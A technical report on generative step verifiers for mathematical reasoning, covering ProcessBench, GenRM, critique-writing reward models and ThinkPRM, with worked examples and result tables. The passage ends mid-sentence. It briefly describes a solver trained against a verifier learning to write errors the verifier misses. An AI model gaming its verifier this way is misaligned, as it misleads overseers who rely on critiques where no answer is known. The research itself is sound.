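# Generative step verifiers: language models that check reasoning by writing critiques

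## What step verifiers do, and what changes when they write

A language model that solves a mathematics problem usually writes out its working in steps, each a line or short paragraph, and ends with an answer. A step verifier is a second model that reads the working of the first, called the solver, and judges whether each step is right given what comes before it. Researchers use step verifiers to pick the best of several attempted solutions, to steer a solution while the solver is still writing it, and to supply rewards in training.

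The first step verifiers returned one number per step and no explanation. Newer ones write a critique before giving a verdict. Some researchers value the critique because a person can read it, while others value it mainly because a model that reasons before it judges tends to judge better.

### Why a right answer is not enough

The simplest way to check a solution is to compare its final answer with a known one. This outcome checking ignores the working, so it passes any solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, such as two sign errors that cancel or a lucky guess. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often this happens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, by having people read the working behind correct answers. For a model trained only on whether its final answers were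 right, the readers found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of those solutions. The estimate is uncertain, falling to 7.9% if both readers must agree on the error and rising to 31.7% if one is enough.

Solutions with correct final answers are more likely to contain a wrong step when the problems are harder. For *PROCESSBENCH*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had mathematicians with doctoral-level training check solutions by twelve open models. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on the competition problems of the MATH dataset, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of Olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The solvers were Qwen and Llama models from 2024, and stronger solvers may well do better, but the share rose with difficulty for every model in the study.

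Step checking locates the error in a solution. In one ProcessBench case, the task is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solver correctly subtracts 360 to get 208, but its third paragraph claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign. This leads toward 28 instead of the correct answer, 152. An outcome check would show only that the answer is wrong, while a step check should identify the error in the third paragraph, even if a later mistake happened to restore the right answer.

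### The scalar step scorer

The older kind of verifier, which the literature calls a discriminative process reward model, is here a scalar step scorer. Its input is the problem x and the solution up to some step t. Its output is a number between 0 and 1, which Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write as

rₜ = σ(f(x, s₁, …, sₜ)),

where f is a language model with a single numerical output and σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Developers train it on steps that carry a label y, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and minimise the binary cross-entropy

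−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)].

For a correct step, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, so training penalizes confident mistakes far more than mild doubt. Checking takes little compute, because one pass of the model over a finished solution scores every step.

Step labels are expensive to collect. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, used human labellers. Its dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels over 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or, if it was ambiguous, neutral. They knew the correct final answer but saw no reference solution, and for most of the data they stopped at the first negative step. The team mostly showed them solutions that the current scorer rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, because the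 scorer had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In smaller experiments that replaced the human labellers with a large scorer, selecting solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MATH-SHEPHERD*, labelled steps without human labellers. For each step, they had a model write eight continuations to a final answer and compared each answer with the known one. The soft label is the fraction of continuations that succeed, and the hard label is 1 if any of them does. If three of the eight succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. Both labels measure whether a solver can still reach the answer from that step, not whether the step is correct, so a wrong step can get a good label if the solver happens to recover from it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) finds that such labels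 are often noisy and highly sensitive to which model writes the continuations.

A third source is a strong general model that reads the solution and labels its steps. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared all three sources on two tasks. In choosing among eight solutions by final answer, scorers trained on sampled continuations did best and those trained on human labels did worst. The ranking reversed for finding the wrong step, where human labels did best with the least data and sampled continuations did worst with the most. The second result deserves more weight because the margins in the choosing task were thin (65.3% average accuracy with model-written labels, 64.9% with human ones). The reversal also fits what the labels measure, since a scorer trained to predict right answers should be good at choosing them. *Unsupervised Process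 Reward Models* (2026) drops both step labels and known answers from training.

### From step scores to better answers

To rank whole solutions, a user needs a single score for each. Lightman's team multiplied the step scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the scores are taken at face value. Wang's team used the lowest step score. Multiplying penalises longer solutions. If every step scores 0.95, the product is 0.77 for five steps and 0.60 for ten, while the minimum is 0.95 for both. In tests by Lightman's team, the choice made little difference, with 78.2% of problems solved using the product and 77.6% using the minimum.

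Those percentages come from best-of-N, in which the solver writes N solutions and the user keeps the one with the highest score. The standard alternative is self-consistency, which takes the most common final answer among many solutions and needs no verifier. With up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the OpenAI scorer beat both self-consistency and a verifier trained on final answers, and its lead grew with N. Because the two verifiers were trained on different data, the team repeated the comparison with smaller models, using the same solutions for both, and step labels again gave better results. A weighted vote combines best-of-N and self-consistency by adding up the scores of solutions that share an answer and choosing the answer with the highest total. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solver on 500 MATH problems, Wang and colleagues report 39.4% for self-consistency, 44.5% for best-of-256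 with their step scorer and 45.2% for the weighted vote. On GSM8K, the weighted vote did slightly worse than the scorer alone.

Guided search uses the scores while the solution is still incomplete. In beam search, as *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) describes it, the solver writes N first steps, the scorer keeps the best N/M, and the solver writes M continuations of each. With N = 16 and M = 4, the scorer keeps four partial solutions each round and the solver extends them into sixteen. In lookahead search, which *LATTS* (2025) describes, the solver writes a few more steps before the verifier scores the current one. The gains from search are uneven. When Uesato's team selected after every step, the rate of wrong answers was 1 to 2 percentage points higher than when they selected among finished solutions. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that, at small budgets, matching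 the search method to the problem's difficulty could nearly outperform best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation.

All of these methods are forms of test-time scaling, which improves results by doing more computation after training, when people use the model.

### Verifiers that write first

A generative step verifier first writes a critique, which gives reasons for judging the step right or wrong and describes any apparent error. It then gives a verdict that takes the critique into account. Developers commonly turn the verdict into a score by taking the probability the model assigns to "yes" at that point as a share of the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Formats vary, and one in *ScalePRM* (2025) has a written rationale and a verdict for every step, then a final verdict on the whole solution.

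Papers use the word "generative" differently. *GenPRM* (2025) distinguishes a model that answers Yes or No directly after each step from one that reasons first, and uses the unqualified name "generative" only for the second. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) applies the word to a verifier whose score is the probability of a special "no error" symbol. In this report, a generative step verifier is one that writes a critique before its verdict, because a bare Yes or No gives a reader no more information than a number does.

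In the cosine problem, a scalar step scorer can give the third paragraph a low score. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, instead wrote a critique of the solution. It tested the claimed identity at 30°, found that cos 150° is the negative of cos 30°, and placed the first error in the third paragraph. A reader who has forgotten trigonometry can repeat the test on a calculator.

QwQ-32B-Preview had no special training as a verifier. Zheng and colleagues only prompted it to review the solution paragraph by paragraph. Any general model will produce a critique and a verdict on request, and researchers call such a model a critic or an "LLM-as-a-judge". A generative step verifier in the stricter sense has been trained for the job, often on step labels like those above. *StepWiser* (2025), for instance, trains its judge on labels from sampled continuations and contrasts it with an earlier step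 judge that relied on prompting alone. When a prompted model scores well, its size and general ability may explain the result more than the written format does.

### How researchers test step checking

Step verifiers are usually tested on ProcessBench, which contains 3,400 solutions. For each one, the verifier must name the earliest wrong step or state that there is none. The test stops at the earliest error because later steps are hard to grade. For example, if a solver finds x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid and still not reach the right answer. Up to five experts labeled each solution, and the team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed, so the hardest cases may be missing.

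The score is called F1. It is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: a, the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier names the right step, and b, the share of correct solutions that it passes:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

A verifier that scores 70% on flawed solutions and 90% on correct ones has an F1 of 2 × 0.7 × 0.9 / 1.6, or about 79%, close to the ordinary average of 80%. The two measures differ more when a verifier does much better on one kind of solution than the other. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct passed every correct GSM8K solution but located the error in only 7.7% of the flawed ones, so its F1 is 14.3%, while its ordinary average would be 54%.

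The original results, from late 2024, compare scalar step scorers with prompted general models (F1 in per cent; the average covers all four problem sets):

| Model | How it checks | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | scalar, sampled-continuation labels | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | scalar, human labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | prompted to critique | 26.8 | 12.7 | 19.9 |
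| GPT-4o | prompted to critique | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | prompted to critique | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | prompted to critique | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The second and third rows share a base model. It scored 56.5% when trained on PRM800K as a scalar step scorer but 19.9% when only prompted to write critiques, so writing alone does not make a weak model a good checker. The three highest-scoring rows are all models that wrote before answering, two of them built for long reasoning. They are also different models from the scorers and used far more computation per solution, so the table does not show how much each of these differences contributed to their scores. ProcessBench also does not grade the critique itself, so a verifier that identifies the right step for a wrong reason receives full credit.

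### Two views of the critique

On the accuracy view, writing a critique helps a verifier judge steps correctly because the critique serves as working memory. Checking a hard step takes several inferences, which a scalar step scorer has to compress into a single pass, while a model that writes can spread them over as many words as it needs. Zheng and colleagues attribute the lead of prompted models to their ability to think more before committing to a judgment. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) treats the length of checking as adjustable and makes its verifier review its own work for up to four rounds, using cues such as "Let me double check". GenRM, an early verifier, also reasons before it grades a solution.

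On the oversight view, the critique is written for a human reader. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that human evaluation becomes more costly as reasoning grows longer, and that once tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty, evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors. During the making of ProcessBench, expert annotators hesitated so much over Olympiad problems that the team gave them reference solutions. A critique that points to a possible error and explains it could serve the same purpose where no reference solution exists. CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques of code for human reviewers, was an early attempt at this.

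One critique could do both jobs, and many papers claim both benefits. The views part on four points.

A critique can be many times longer than the step it checks, and the same computation could instead generate more solutions for a larger vote. If the only goal is accuracy, the choice depends on which use of computation produces more correct answers. Someone who wants critiques for oversight can accept using more computation, because a vote provides no reasons for a human to read.

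They also differ over whether the critique has to be true. A sound critique is one whose claimed errors exist in the solution. If only the verdict counts, an unsound critique that ends in the right verdict does no harm, whereas a person who acts on it may "correct" a step that was fine. A separate property is faithfulness, meaning that the verdict depends on the reasons written down. (Some papers use "faithful" for what is here called sound.)

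The judge is the person or model that makes the final decision. If the oversight view is right, a judge less capable than the solver will decide better with a critique than without one. The accuracy view doesn't imply this, because best-of-N can use the verdict without anyone reading the critique.

The last disagreement is about training. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains that step rewards give the solver more to learn from because they arrive throughout a solution, while an outcome reward arrives only at the end. Lightman's team argued that step rewards are also safer, because they reward reasoning that people endorse. But a solver trained against a verifier may learn to write errors that the verifier misses. On the accuracy view, this is a loss of performance that a test against known answers can reveal, but it is worse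 on the oversight view because people who depend on the critiques are often working on problems where nobody has the answer.

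## The accuracy case: a verifier judges better when it reasons first

In early 2024, a developer who wanted a language model to check solutions had two main options, a trained scalar scorer or a general model prompted to act as a judge. The scorer made no use of the model's ability to write, and the prompted judge was usually less accurate on reasoning problems. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) combined the two approaches by training a verifier, GenRM, to write out its checking before giving a verdict. GenRM is the clearest early case for the view that a language model can compute by writing.

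GenRM's critiques go through a solution step by step, but it gives only one verdict, on the final answer, and its training labels come from comparing final answers. The baseline scalar scorer also returns one number per solution. These results are therefore only indirect evidence about step checking, although the argument for writing a critique first is the same.

### The verdict as a word

The simplest version of GenRM writes no critique. It receives the problem x, the solution s and the question q, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". Its score is the probability it gives to "Yes" as the next word:

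r = p(Yes | x, s, q).

The verifier is trained like any language model, by raising the probability of the next word in the training text. That word is "Yes" after a correct solution and "No" after an incorrect one, with equal numbers of each. A solution's score is the probability the verifier assigns to "Yes", which reflects its confidence. Two solutions that both get a "Yes" might score 0.95 and 0.60, so best-of-N can rank one above the other.

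Because the verdict is ordinary text, the same model can also train on correct solutions. The joint loss is

L = L_verify + λ L_solve,

where each term adds up −log p(next word | everything before it), over verification examples in L_verify and over correct solutions in L_solve. The weight λ sets how much solving goes into the mix. The team used 1/4 for grade-school mathematics.

In the full version, the verifier writes a critique c before it answers the question:

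r = p(Yes | x, s, c, q), with c sampled from p(c | x, s).

Whatever the verifier worked out in the critique is now part of the text it reads when it gives the verdict. A second run on the same solution may produce a different critique and a different score, so the team sampled K critiques and averaged:

r_K = (1/K) × [p(Yes | x, s, c₁, q) + … + p(Yes | x, s, c_K, q)].

This average estimates the probability of "Yes" over all the critiques the verifier could write, weighted by how likely it is to write each one. The paper calls the method majority voting, although it averages probabilities rather than counting votes. K is 32 unless otherwise noted. A scalar scorer returns the same number every time, so averaging repeated runs would not change its score.

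### Where the training critiques came from

Training a verifier to write critiques requires example critiques, and human-written ones are expensive. One alternative is to have a model check many solutions and keep the critiques that end in the right verdict. Zhang and colleagues found that this leaves many poor critiques in the data. Bad reasoning often passes the filter because there are only two possible verdicts, so a model that guesses is right half the time.

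To fix this, they showed the model a reference solution while it wrote critiques. The reference could be any model-written solution that reached the correct answer. The prompt told the model to act as a mathematics teacher and use the reference to find any wrong step. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the solutions and the critiques for the grade-school problems, so the method did not need a model stronger than the solver.

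The team then kept only critiques whose verdict agreed with an automatic check of the final answer. They also dropped a solution unless more than half of its critiques agreed with that check, because the check is sometimes wrong and some solutions reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

The verifier's training data does not include the reference solution, so GenRM learned to write critiques as if it had one. Its critiques contain many lines headed "Expected Answer", and it has to work out that answer itself. In effect, it learned to solve each step again and compare its result with the one given.

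Verifiers trained on reference-guided critiques did significantly better than those trained on critiques written without a reference. This suggests that the benefit doesn't come only from producing more words before the verdict, because then the quality of the training critiques should matter little. Training on several critiques of each solution also helped, and the team suspects that this kept the verifier from learning the errors of any single critique.

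The team used a program to generate flawless critiques for two string puzzles. In one, the task is to give the last letter of each word in a list, and the critique checks each letter in turn. Trained on these critiques, GenRM chose among solutions almost as well as a perfect verifier would. The puzzles are artificial, but the result suggests that noise in the training critiques limits performance on mathematics more than the method does.

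### What a critique can catch

In one test problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package. He replaces it with Netflix for $10 a month and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each but are 20% off when bundled. How much does he save? The solver missed the word "each", so it priced the bundle at $10 × 80% = $8, added Netflix to get $18, and answered $42. The two services actually cost $20 before the discount and $16 after it, so Tim pays $26 and saves $34.

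The scalar scorer gave this solution 0.999. GenRM wrote a critique that marked the bundle price as incorrect, recalculated it as $16, carried the correction through to $34 and ended in "No". GenRM's average score over 32 critiques was 0.0015. The scalar scorer's mistake is understandable because all the arithmetic in the solution is correct. To find the error, a checker has to return to the problem and work out the joint price of the two services. It can work through these steps in a written critique.

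GenRM was less reliable on a harder problem from the MATH dataset, which asks for the slope and intercept of the line given by x = 8 + 2t and y = −1 + 3t. The solver correctly reached y = −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 but simplified it to (3/2)x − 23/2, when the constant should be −13. Both verifiers had trained only on grade-school problems. The scalar scorer gave the solution 0.827. In the critique printed in the paper, GenRM works out the constant correctly and rejects the solution, but its average score over all 32 critiques was 0.438, so the printed critique alone makes it look much surer than it was. If each critique ended close to certain that the solution was right or wrong, about 14 of them would have approved it.

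Suppose a verifier writes three critiques of the streaming solution and averages the probabilities it gives to "Yes". In the first, it recalculates the bundle at $16 and gives 0.02. In the second, it writes only that $18 looks low for three services, and gives 0.10. In the third, it overlooks "each", approves every line and gives 0.96. The average is (0.02 + 0.10 + 0.96) / 3 = 0.36. A correct solution to the same problem might get 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, and so score higher with an average of 0.75. With only one critique per solution, the wrong solution would score higher whenever the verifier wrote the approving critique, which would be a third of the time if the three critiques were equally likely.

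Averaging removes only the errors that vary from one critique to the next. If the verifier overlooked the word "each" in nine critiques out of ten, a larger K would just make the wrong score more stable.

### How large the gains are

The best-known GenRM results compare it with a solver that has no verifier. Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% of GSM8K problems in a single attempt and 93.4% when GenRM chose among 16 attempts. On 500 MATH problems, its accuracy rose from 28% to 44.6% when GenRM chose among 32 attempts, although GenRM was trained only on grade-school problems. Any competent verifier would provide much of these gains, because having many attempts to choose from is a large advantage.

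The accuracy view needs a comparison with a scalar scorer. Zhang and colleagues give one for four mathematics subjects in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, again with verifiers trained only on grade-school problems (per cent of questions solved):

| Subject | GenRM chooses | Scalar scorer chooses | GenRM's lead over the scorer | One attempt, no verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 91.1 | 90.6 | 0.5 | 80.1 |
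| High-school mathematics | 76.1 | 74.8 | 1.3 | 52.2 |
| College mathematics | 56.1 | 53.0 | 3.1 | 47.6 |
| Abstract algebra | 53.5 | 50.0 | 3.5 | 37.9 |

On elementary mathematics, GenRM gains 11 points over a single attempt, and the scalar scorer gains 10.5. On college mathematics, GenRM gains 8.5 points and the scalar scorer 5.4. GenRM's lead grows with the difficulty of the subject, as the accuracy view predicts. However, the comparison covers only four subjects, and a lead of about three points is modest.

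The team also reports that on MATH, GenRM needed 6.4 times fewer solutions than the scalar scorer to reach the same result, or about 5 solutions instead of 32. That figure counts only the solver's work. Checking five solutions with 32 critiques each takes 160 critiques, while the scalar scorer makes 32 short passes, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better at equal total compute.

In GenRM's other main comparison, trained verifiers built on small Gemma models beat a prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro that wrote the same number of critiques. The GenRM team concluded that training was necessary, but o1-mini's later ProcessBench results showed that a much stronger model can do well without verifier training.

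### Is it the writing that helps?

The best evidence comes from the version of GenRM that writes no critique. It did about as well as the scalar scorer or slightly better, and adding the critique improved results substantially. The full version's lead is therefore unlikely to come from giving the verdict as a word instead of a number.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this. A language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and scores each possible next word by combining h with a set of weights w for that word. The odds of "Yes" against "No" are then given by

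log [p(Yes) / p(No)] = (w_Yes − w_No) · h.

A scalar scorer computes w · h from the same kind of list. Both methods take one weighted sum of h, with no extra computation before they judge. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that the two also behave similarly. Their main conclusions about how scalar reward models generalise to new data also held for models that use the probability of "Yes" without a critique.

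The full version of GenRM differs from the direct one in more than writing a critique before it judges. It also averages over 32 critiques, though this cannot explain the whole gain, because a single critique was enough to beat the scalar scorer on college mathematics. Its training data is also much richer. The direct verifier's data only marks a solution as wrong, while critiques also show where the error is and what the correct value would be. Some of the gain may therefore come from the richer training data rather than from writing a critique before judging. To separate the two effects, a test could train a verifier on critiques and then make it judge without writing one.

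Reasoning first also helps a model that hasn't been trained to judge, a gain that better training cannot explain. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, which of two responses to a general request was better. It agreed with the dataset's preferences 52.25% of the time when it answered directly, barely above chance, and 67.75% of the time when it reasoned first. On RewardBench, a collection of such pairs that covers chat, reasoning and safety, the figures were 60.6% and 75.2%. The reasoning runs also used a majority vote over 32 samples, but in the same study voting added only 1.6 to 4.9 points to trained models, so it probably explains less than half of the roughly 15-point gains.

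Together, these results are good evidence that writing improves judgement when the model and its training labels stay the same. They are less informative about how much of GenRM's lead comes from the writing.

### Training one model to solve and to verify

GenRM tests whether learning to solve problems makes a model better at checking solutions. It compares verifiers trained on the joint loss with the default λ against verifiers trained with λ = 0, meaning no solving examples. The jointly trained verifiers did better on every task, with or without critiques, but too much solving data made verification worse.

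Adding critiques to a solver's training data also made the solver more likely to produce at least one correct solution among N attempts. The team measured this with a perfect verifier choosing the solution, so the improvement came from the solutions rather than from better selection. The gain was larger on the string puzzles, where a program had written flawless critiques, than on GSM8K, where the critiques could contain errors.

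A plausible explanation is that solving and verifying share most of their content. GenRM's critiques recalculate each step, so practice at solving also trains much of what verifying requires. But a verifier does not always need to be able to solve. Razin and colleagues trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The models told valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, yet could not produce any valid routes. These models wrote no critiques. They scored each route by comparing the probability they gave it with the probability the model gave it before training. Solving ability may matter more for a verifier that has to write out its checking.

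Later work has brought the two tasks closer together. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trains a single model to write a critique after each step of its own solution. The model is trained by reinforcement learning, with one reward for a correct final answer, another for a last critique that correctly judges whether that answer is right, and a third for critiques in the proper format. The critiques of earlier steps have no labels, so the model learns to write them only through their effect on the end of the solution.

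### Reward models that critique before they score

While the GenRM team worked on mathematics, other researchers applied the same idea to reward models, which score responses by how much people would prefer them. Developers usually train these on pairs of responses with the Bradley–Terry loss,

−log σ(r(better) − r(worse)),

which is small when the preferred response scores well above the other.

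Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, kept this loss but had their model, CLoud, write a critique of each response before scoring it. A separate output layer reads the prompt, the response and the critique and returns a number as the score, whereas GenRM uses the probability of a word. The team first trained CLoud to imitate critiques written by a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B. They then had CLoud write its own critiques of the training responses and trained the scoring layer on those.

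On RewardBench, CLoud chose the preferred response more often than an ordinary reward model built on the same base, by 4.65 percentage points with 8 billion parameters and 5.84 with 70 billion. The gain was smaller when the models picked the best of 16 responses to difficult user requests: a language model judge preferred CLoud's picks to a fixed competitor's responses 1.84 and 0.89 points more often than it preferred the ordinary model's picks. Training the scoring layer on the larger model's critiques, instead of CLoud's own, lowered RewardBench accuracy by 5.6 and 3.0 points. The scoring layer apparently has to be trained on the kind of critiques it will later receive, including their mistakes.

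Mahan and colleagues used neither the larger model nor the separate scoring layer. Their model compares two responses, reasons in words and names the better one. They first trained it to imitate its own critiques that had led to the right choice. This did not improve accuracy on general requests, which was 67.75% before training and 67.4% after. This fits the GenRM team's warning that filtering critiques by their verdicts often lets guesses through. Accuracy rose to 73.9% when they also used critiques that had led to the wrong choice and trained the model to prefer the successful ones.

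That figure only matched ordinary reward models on the same kind of data, and the model with critiques did worse on reasoning problems, at 90.2% against about 94%. Its advantage appeared on unfamiliar data. After training on one set of reasoning problems, it scored 87.2% on the reasoning part of RewardBench. A version trained to name the better response without reasoning scored 70.8%, and the ordinary Bradley–Terry model did worse than chance. GenRM's lead over the scalar scorer was likewise clearest on problems harder than those it had trained on. A scorer that judges in one pass may learn surface patterns that work only on the training distribution, while a model that works through the content can still use its reasoning when those patterns change.

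Studies differ on how much it helps to average the scores from several critiques. GenRM improved steadily with more critiques, and Mahan's team found gains on every test. For CLoud, averaging over up to 16 critiques helped only on reasoning, by at most 0.70 points for the smaller model and 0.49 for the larger. Within reasoning, the gains were consistent only for responses of one or two sentences, and accuracy on longer ones fell after eight critiques. One possible reason is that CLoud's training critiques, unlike GenRM's, were not filtered for correctness. If the model's critiques of a long solution tend to share the same mistake, averaging cannot remove it. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

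### From right verdicts to better critiques

Critique-writing reward models have since spread beyond mathematics. *MM-RLHF* (2025) applies CLoud's design, in which the model writes a critique and a separate layer then assigns a score, to models that handle images as well as text. It uses human annotations to train the model to write critiques. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) treats critique-writing reward models as a separate category and notes that their critiques can also suggest how to improve a response.

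A more important change concerns what the critique has to get right. GenRM's training rewards a critique for ending in the correct verdict, but some of its critiques reach that verdict and still misplace the error. In one problem, John is 28 and was twice Jim's age 20 years ago, and the solver must find Jim's present age. The solver let Jim's age 20 years ago be x and John's be 2x, then subtracted 20 from both as if these were their present ages, and concluded that Jim is 44. GenRM correctly rejected the answer and worked out that Jim is 24. But it marked the mistaken subtraction and the equation built on it as correct, and placed the error in the last step.

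Some recent methods grade the content of critiques directly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares a model's critique with critiques written by people. It combines precision, the share of the model's points that match a human point, and recall, the share of human points that the model also makes, into an F1 score. If a model makes four points, a human makes five, and two match, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.4 and F1 is 0.44. *EnGRICH* (2026) first uses a model to split each critique into single claims, leaving vague and mistaken claims unchanged. This model is not shown the human critiques or the preferred response, so it cannot alter a critique to match them.

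Human critiques exist for only a small share of the problems a verifier might have to check. For mathematics, developers more often ask the verifier for a verdict on every step, as ThinkPRM does, so that a critique that blames the wrong step no longer counts as a success.

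## The accuracy case extended to every step

Asking a verifier for a verdict on every step also makes lucky guesses much rarer. If the verifier must locate the first error in a ten-step solution, it has eleven possible answers (any of the ten steps, or no error), compared with two for a verdict on the whole solution. Developers who filter training critiques by their step verdicts therefore keep fewer bad ones. However, this filtering requires step labels, which are expensive.

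### Getting a reasoning model to finish

ThinkPRM, the verifier in *Process Reward Models That Think*, is built on open reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. Its developers first tried prompting these models to check solutions, but many critiques never reached a verdict. Some models solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens (words or word fragments). Accurate critiques from the 14-billion-parameter model were mostly under 3,000 tokens, while inaccurate ones clustered between 7,000 and 8,000.

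In one such case, the solution evaluates the continued fraction 1 + 1/(1 + 2/(1 + 1/(1 + 2/(1 + …)))). The model found a faulty expansion in step 6 and concluded that the solution was wrong from there on. It then checked the value numerically. Its algebra gave √2, which is correct, but its numerical estimate was 2.414, the value of the denominator under the first fraction bar. Unable to reconcile the two numbers, it repeated the same derivation over and over and never gave the verdict it had already reached.

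The remedy was a small amount of training on critiques that finish. The team took solutions from PRM800K, OpenAI's human-labelled dataset, and had QwQ-32B-Preview write four step-by-step critiques of each. They kept a critique only if every step had a readable verdict that matched the human label and the critique was no longer than 4,096 tokens. They stopped at 1,000 critiques, split about evenly between correct and incorrect solutions. The critiques average 1,037 tokens and contain 8,099 step verdicts in total, of which only 625 are "incorrect". Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on them took an hour and a half on one GPU. After writing its critique, the trained verifier answers "Is the solution correct?", and the probability it assigns to "yes" is the solution's score.

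Training changed the results on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench as follows (per cent):

| Base model | F1, prompted | F1, trained | No usable verdict, prompted | No usable verdict, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 | 76.3 | 51.4 | 1.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 | 73.4 | 18.2 | 1.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 | 87.3 | 13.3 | 2.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 73.1 | 7.9 | 15.1 |

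Much of the gain probably comes from learning to finish critiques with a verdict. If a missing verdict counts as wrong, the prompted 14B model scores about 84 on the solutions where it gives a verdict. Giving one 97.7% of the time would by itself raise its overall score to about 82, nearly two thirds of the way to 87.3. This estimate is rough, because the unfinished critiques may be on harder solutions. Training also seems to improve judgement, since QwQ-32B-Preview's F1 rose by more than 22 points even though it failed to give a verdict more often after training.

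These scores seem to measure an easier task than the usual ProcessBench score does, so they should not be compared with the F1 scores of the other systems. The prompted verifiers only had to say whether the whole solution was correct. The paper puts random guessing at 39.1%, far higher than guessing the number of the first wrong step would score.

### A hundredth of the labels

For comparison, the team trained scalar step scorers from the same base models on all of PRM800K, about 712,000 labels. ThinkPRM-14B used about 1% as many labels and beat its scalar counterpart on ProcessBench by up to 8 points. The label counts overstate the difference in training data, because ThinkPRM was also trained on about a million tokens of reasoning written by a 32-billion-parameter model, which the scalar scorers were not.

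*Process Reward Models That Think* also tests whether the verifier helps a solver reach more right answers. Most of these tests are small:

| Test | Problems | Use of the verifier | ThinkPRM against the scalar scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 100 | beam search | ahead by about 5 points, or 5 problems |
| MATH-500 | 100 | choosing among N solutions | equal or ahead at every N |
| AIME 2024, a US competition | 30 | choosing among N solutions | ahead |
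| Doctoral-level physics questions (GPQA) | 86 | choosing among 32 solutions | ahead by 8 points, or about 7 questions |
| Programming tasks (LiveCodeBench) | 200 | choosing among N solutions | ahead by 4.5 points, or 9 tasks |

An accuracy measured on 86 questions has a standard error of about 5 points, so the physics result alone is weak evidence. It also comes from the largest number of solutions, where the scalar scorer's accuracy dropped sharply. The tests together make a stronger case, because ThinkPRM was never clearly behind and its advantage was mainly on the harder problems in both MATH-500 and physics. Physics and programming matter most for the accuracy view, because both verifiers had trained only on mathematics. ThinkPRM, which reasons in writing, held up better on this unfamiliar material, and Mahan and colleagues saw the same pattern in their tests.

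Training on 65,000 critiques instead of 1,000 improved results on MATH-500 but worsened them outside mathematics.

### Checking longer and checking again

A generative verifier can use extra computation in two ways. In parallel checking, it writes several independent critiques and averages their scores, as GenRM did. In sequential checking, it finishes one critique and then receives a cue to check again, with the first critique still in its context.

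With sequential checking on 200 Omni-MATH solutions, ThinkPRM kept improving as its critiques got longer and ended 15 F1 points above the scalar scorer. The prompted version of the same model got worse beyond 16,000 tokens. With parallel checking on MATH-500, averaging four critiques raised accuracy, but averaging eight added little more. At equal token budgets, the two methods performed about equally well, with parallel checking slightly ahead when choosing among eight solutions.

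A verifier that rereads its first critique can find a mistake in it, but the verdict it has already written may also sway it. Independent critiques avoid that bias but give up the chance to correct an earlier critique, so there is reason to expect the two methods to perform similarly.

A similar bias appears within a single critique. *Process Reward Models That Think* reports that once the verifier has marked a step incorrect, it becomes more likely to mark later steps incorrect too, which the paper calls step label interference. Some of this is reasonable, because steps that rely on an earlier error are often wrong too. But if the verifier flags a correct step by mistake, it may also reject the correct steps that follow. ProcessBench does not penalise these additional mistakes, since it counts only the earliest flagged step, but they matter to anyone who uses the score of every step.

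### Running code inside the critique

Written arithmetic can go wrong, so GenPRM adds a program to each critique. For each step, the verifier writes an analysis and then a short piece of code that tests the step. A computer runs the code, and the output goes into the text before the verifier gives its verdict. If a step claims that the first 20 squares add up to 2,780, the program adds them and prints 2,870. The score for step t is

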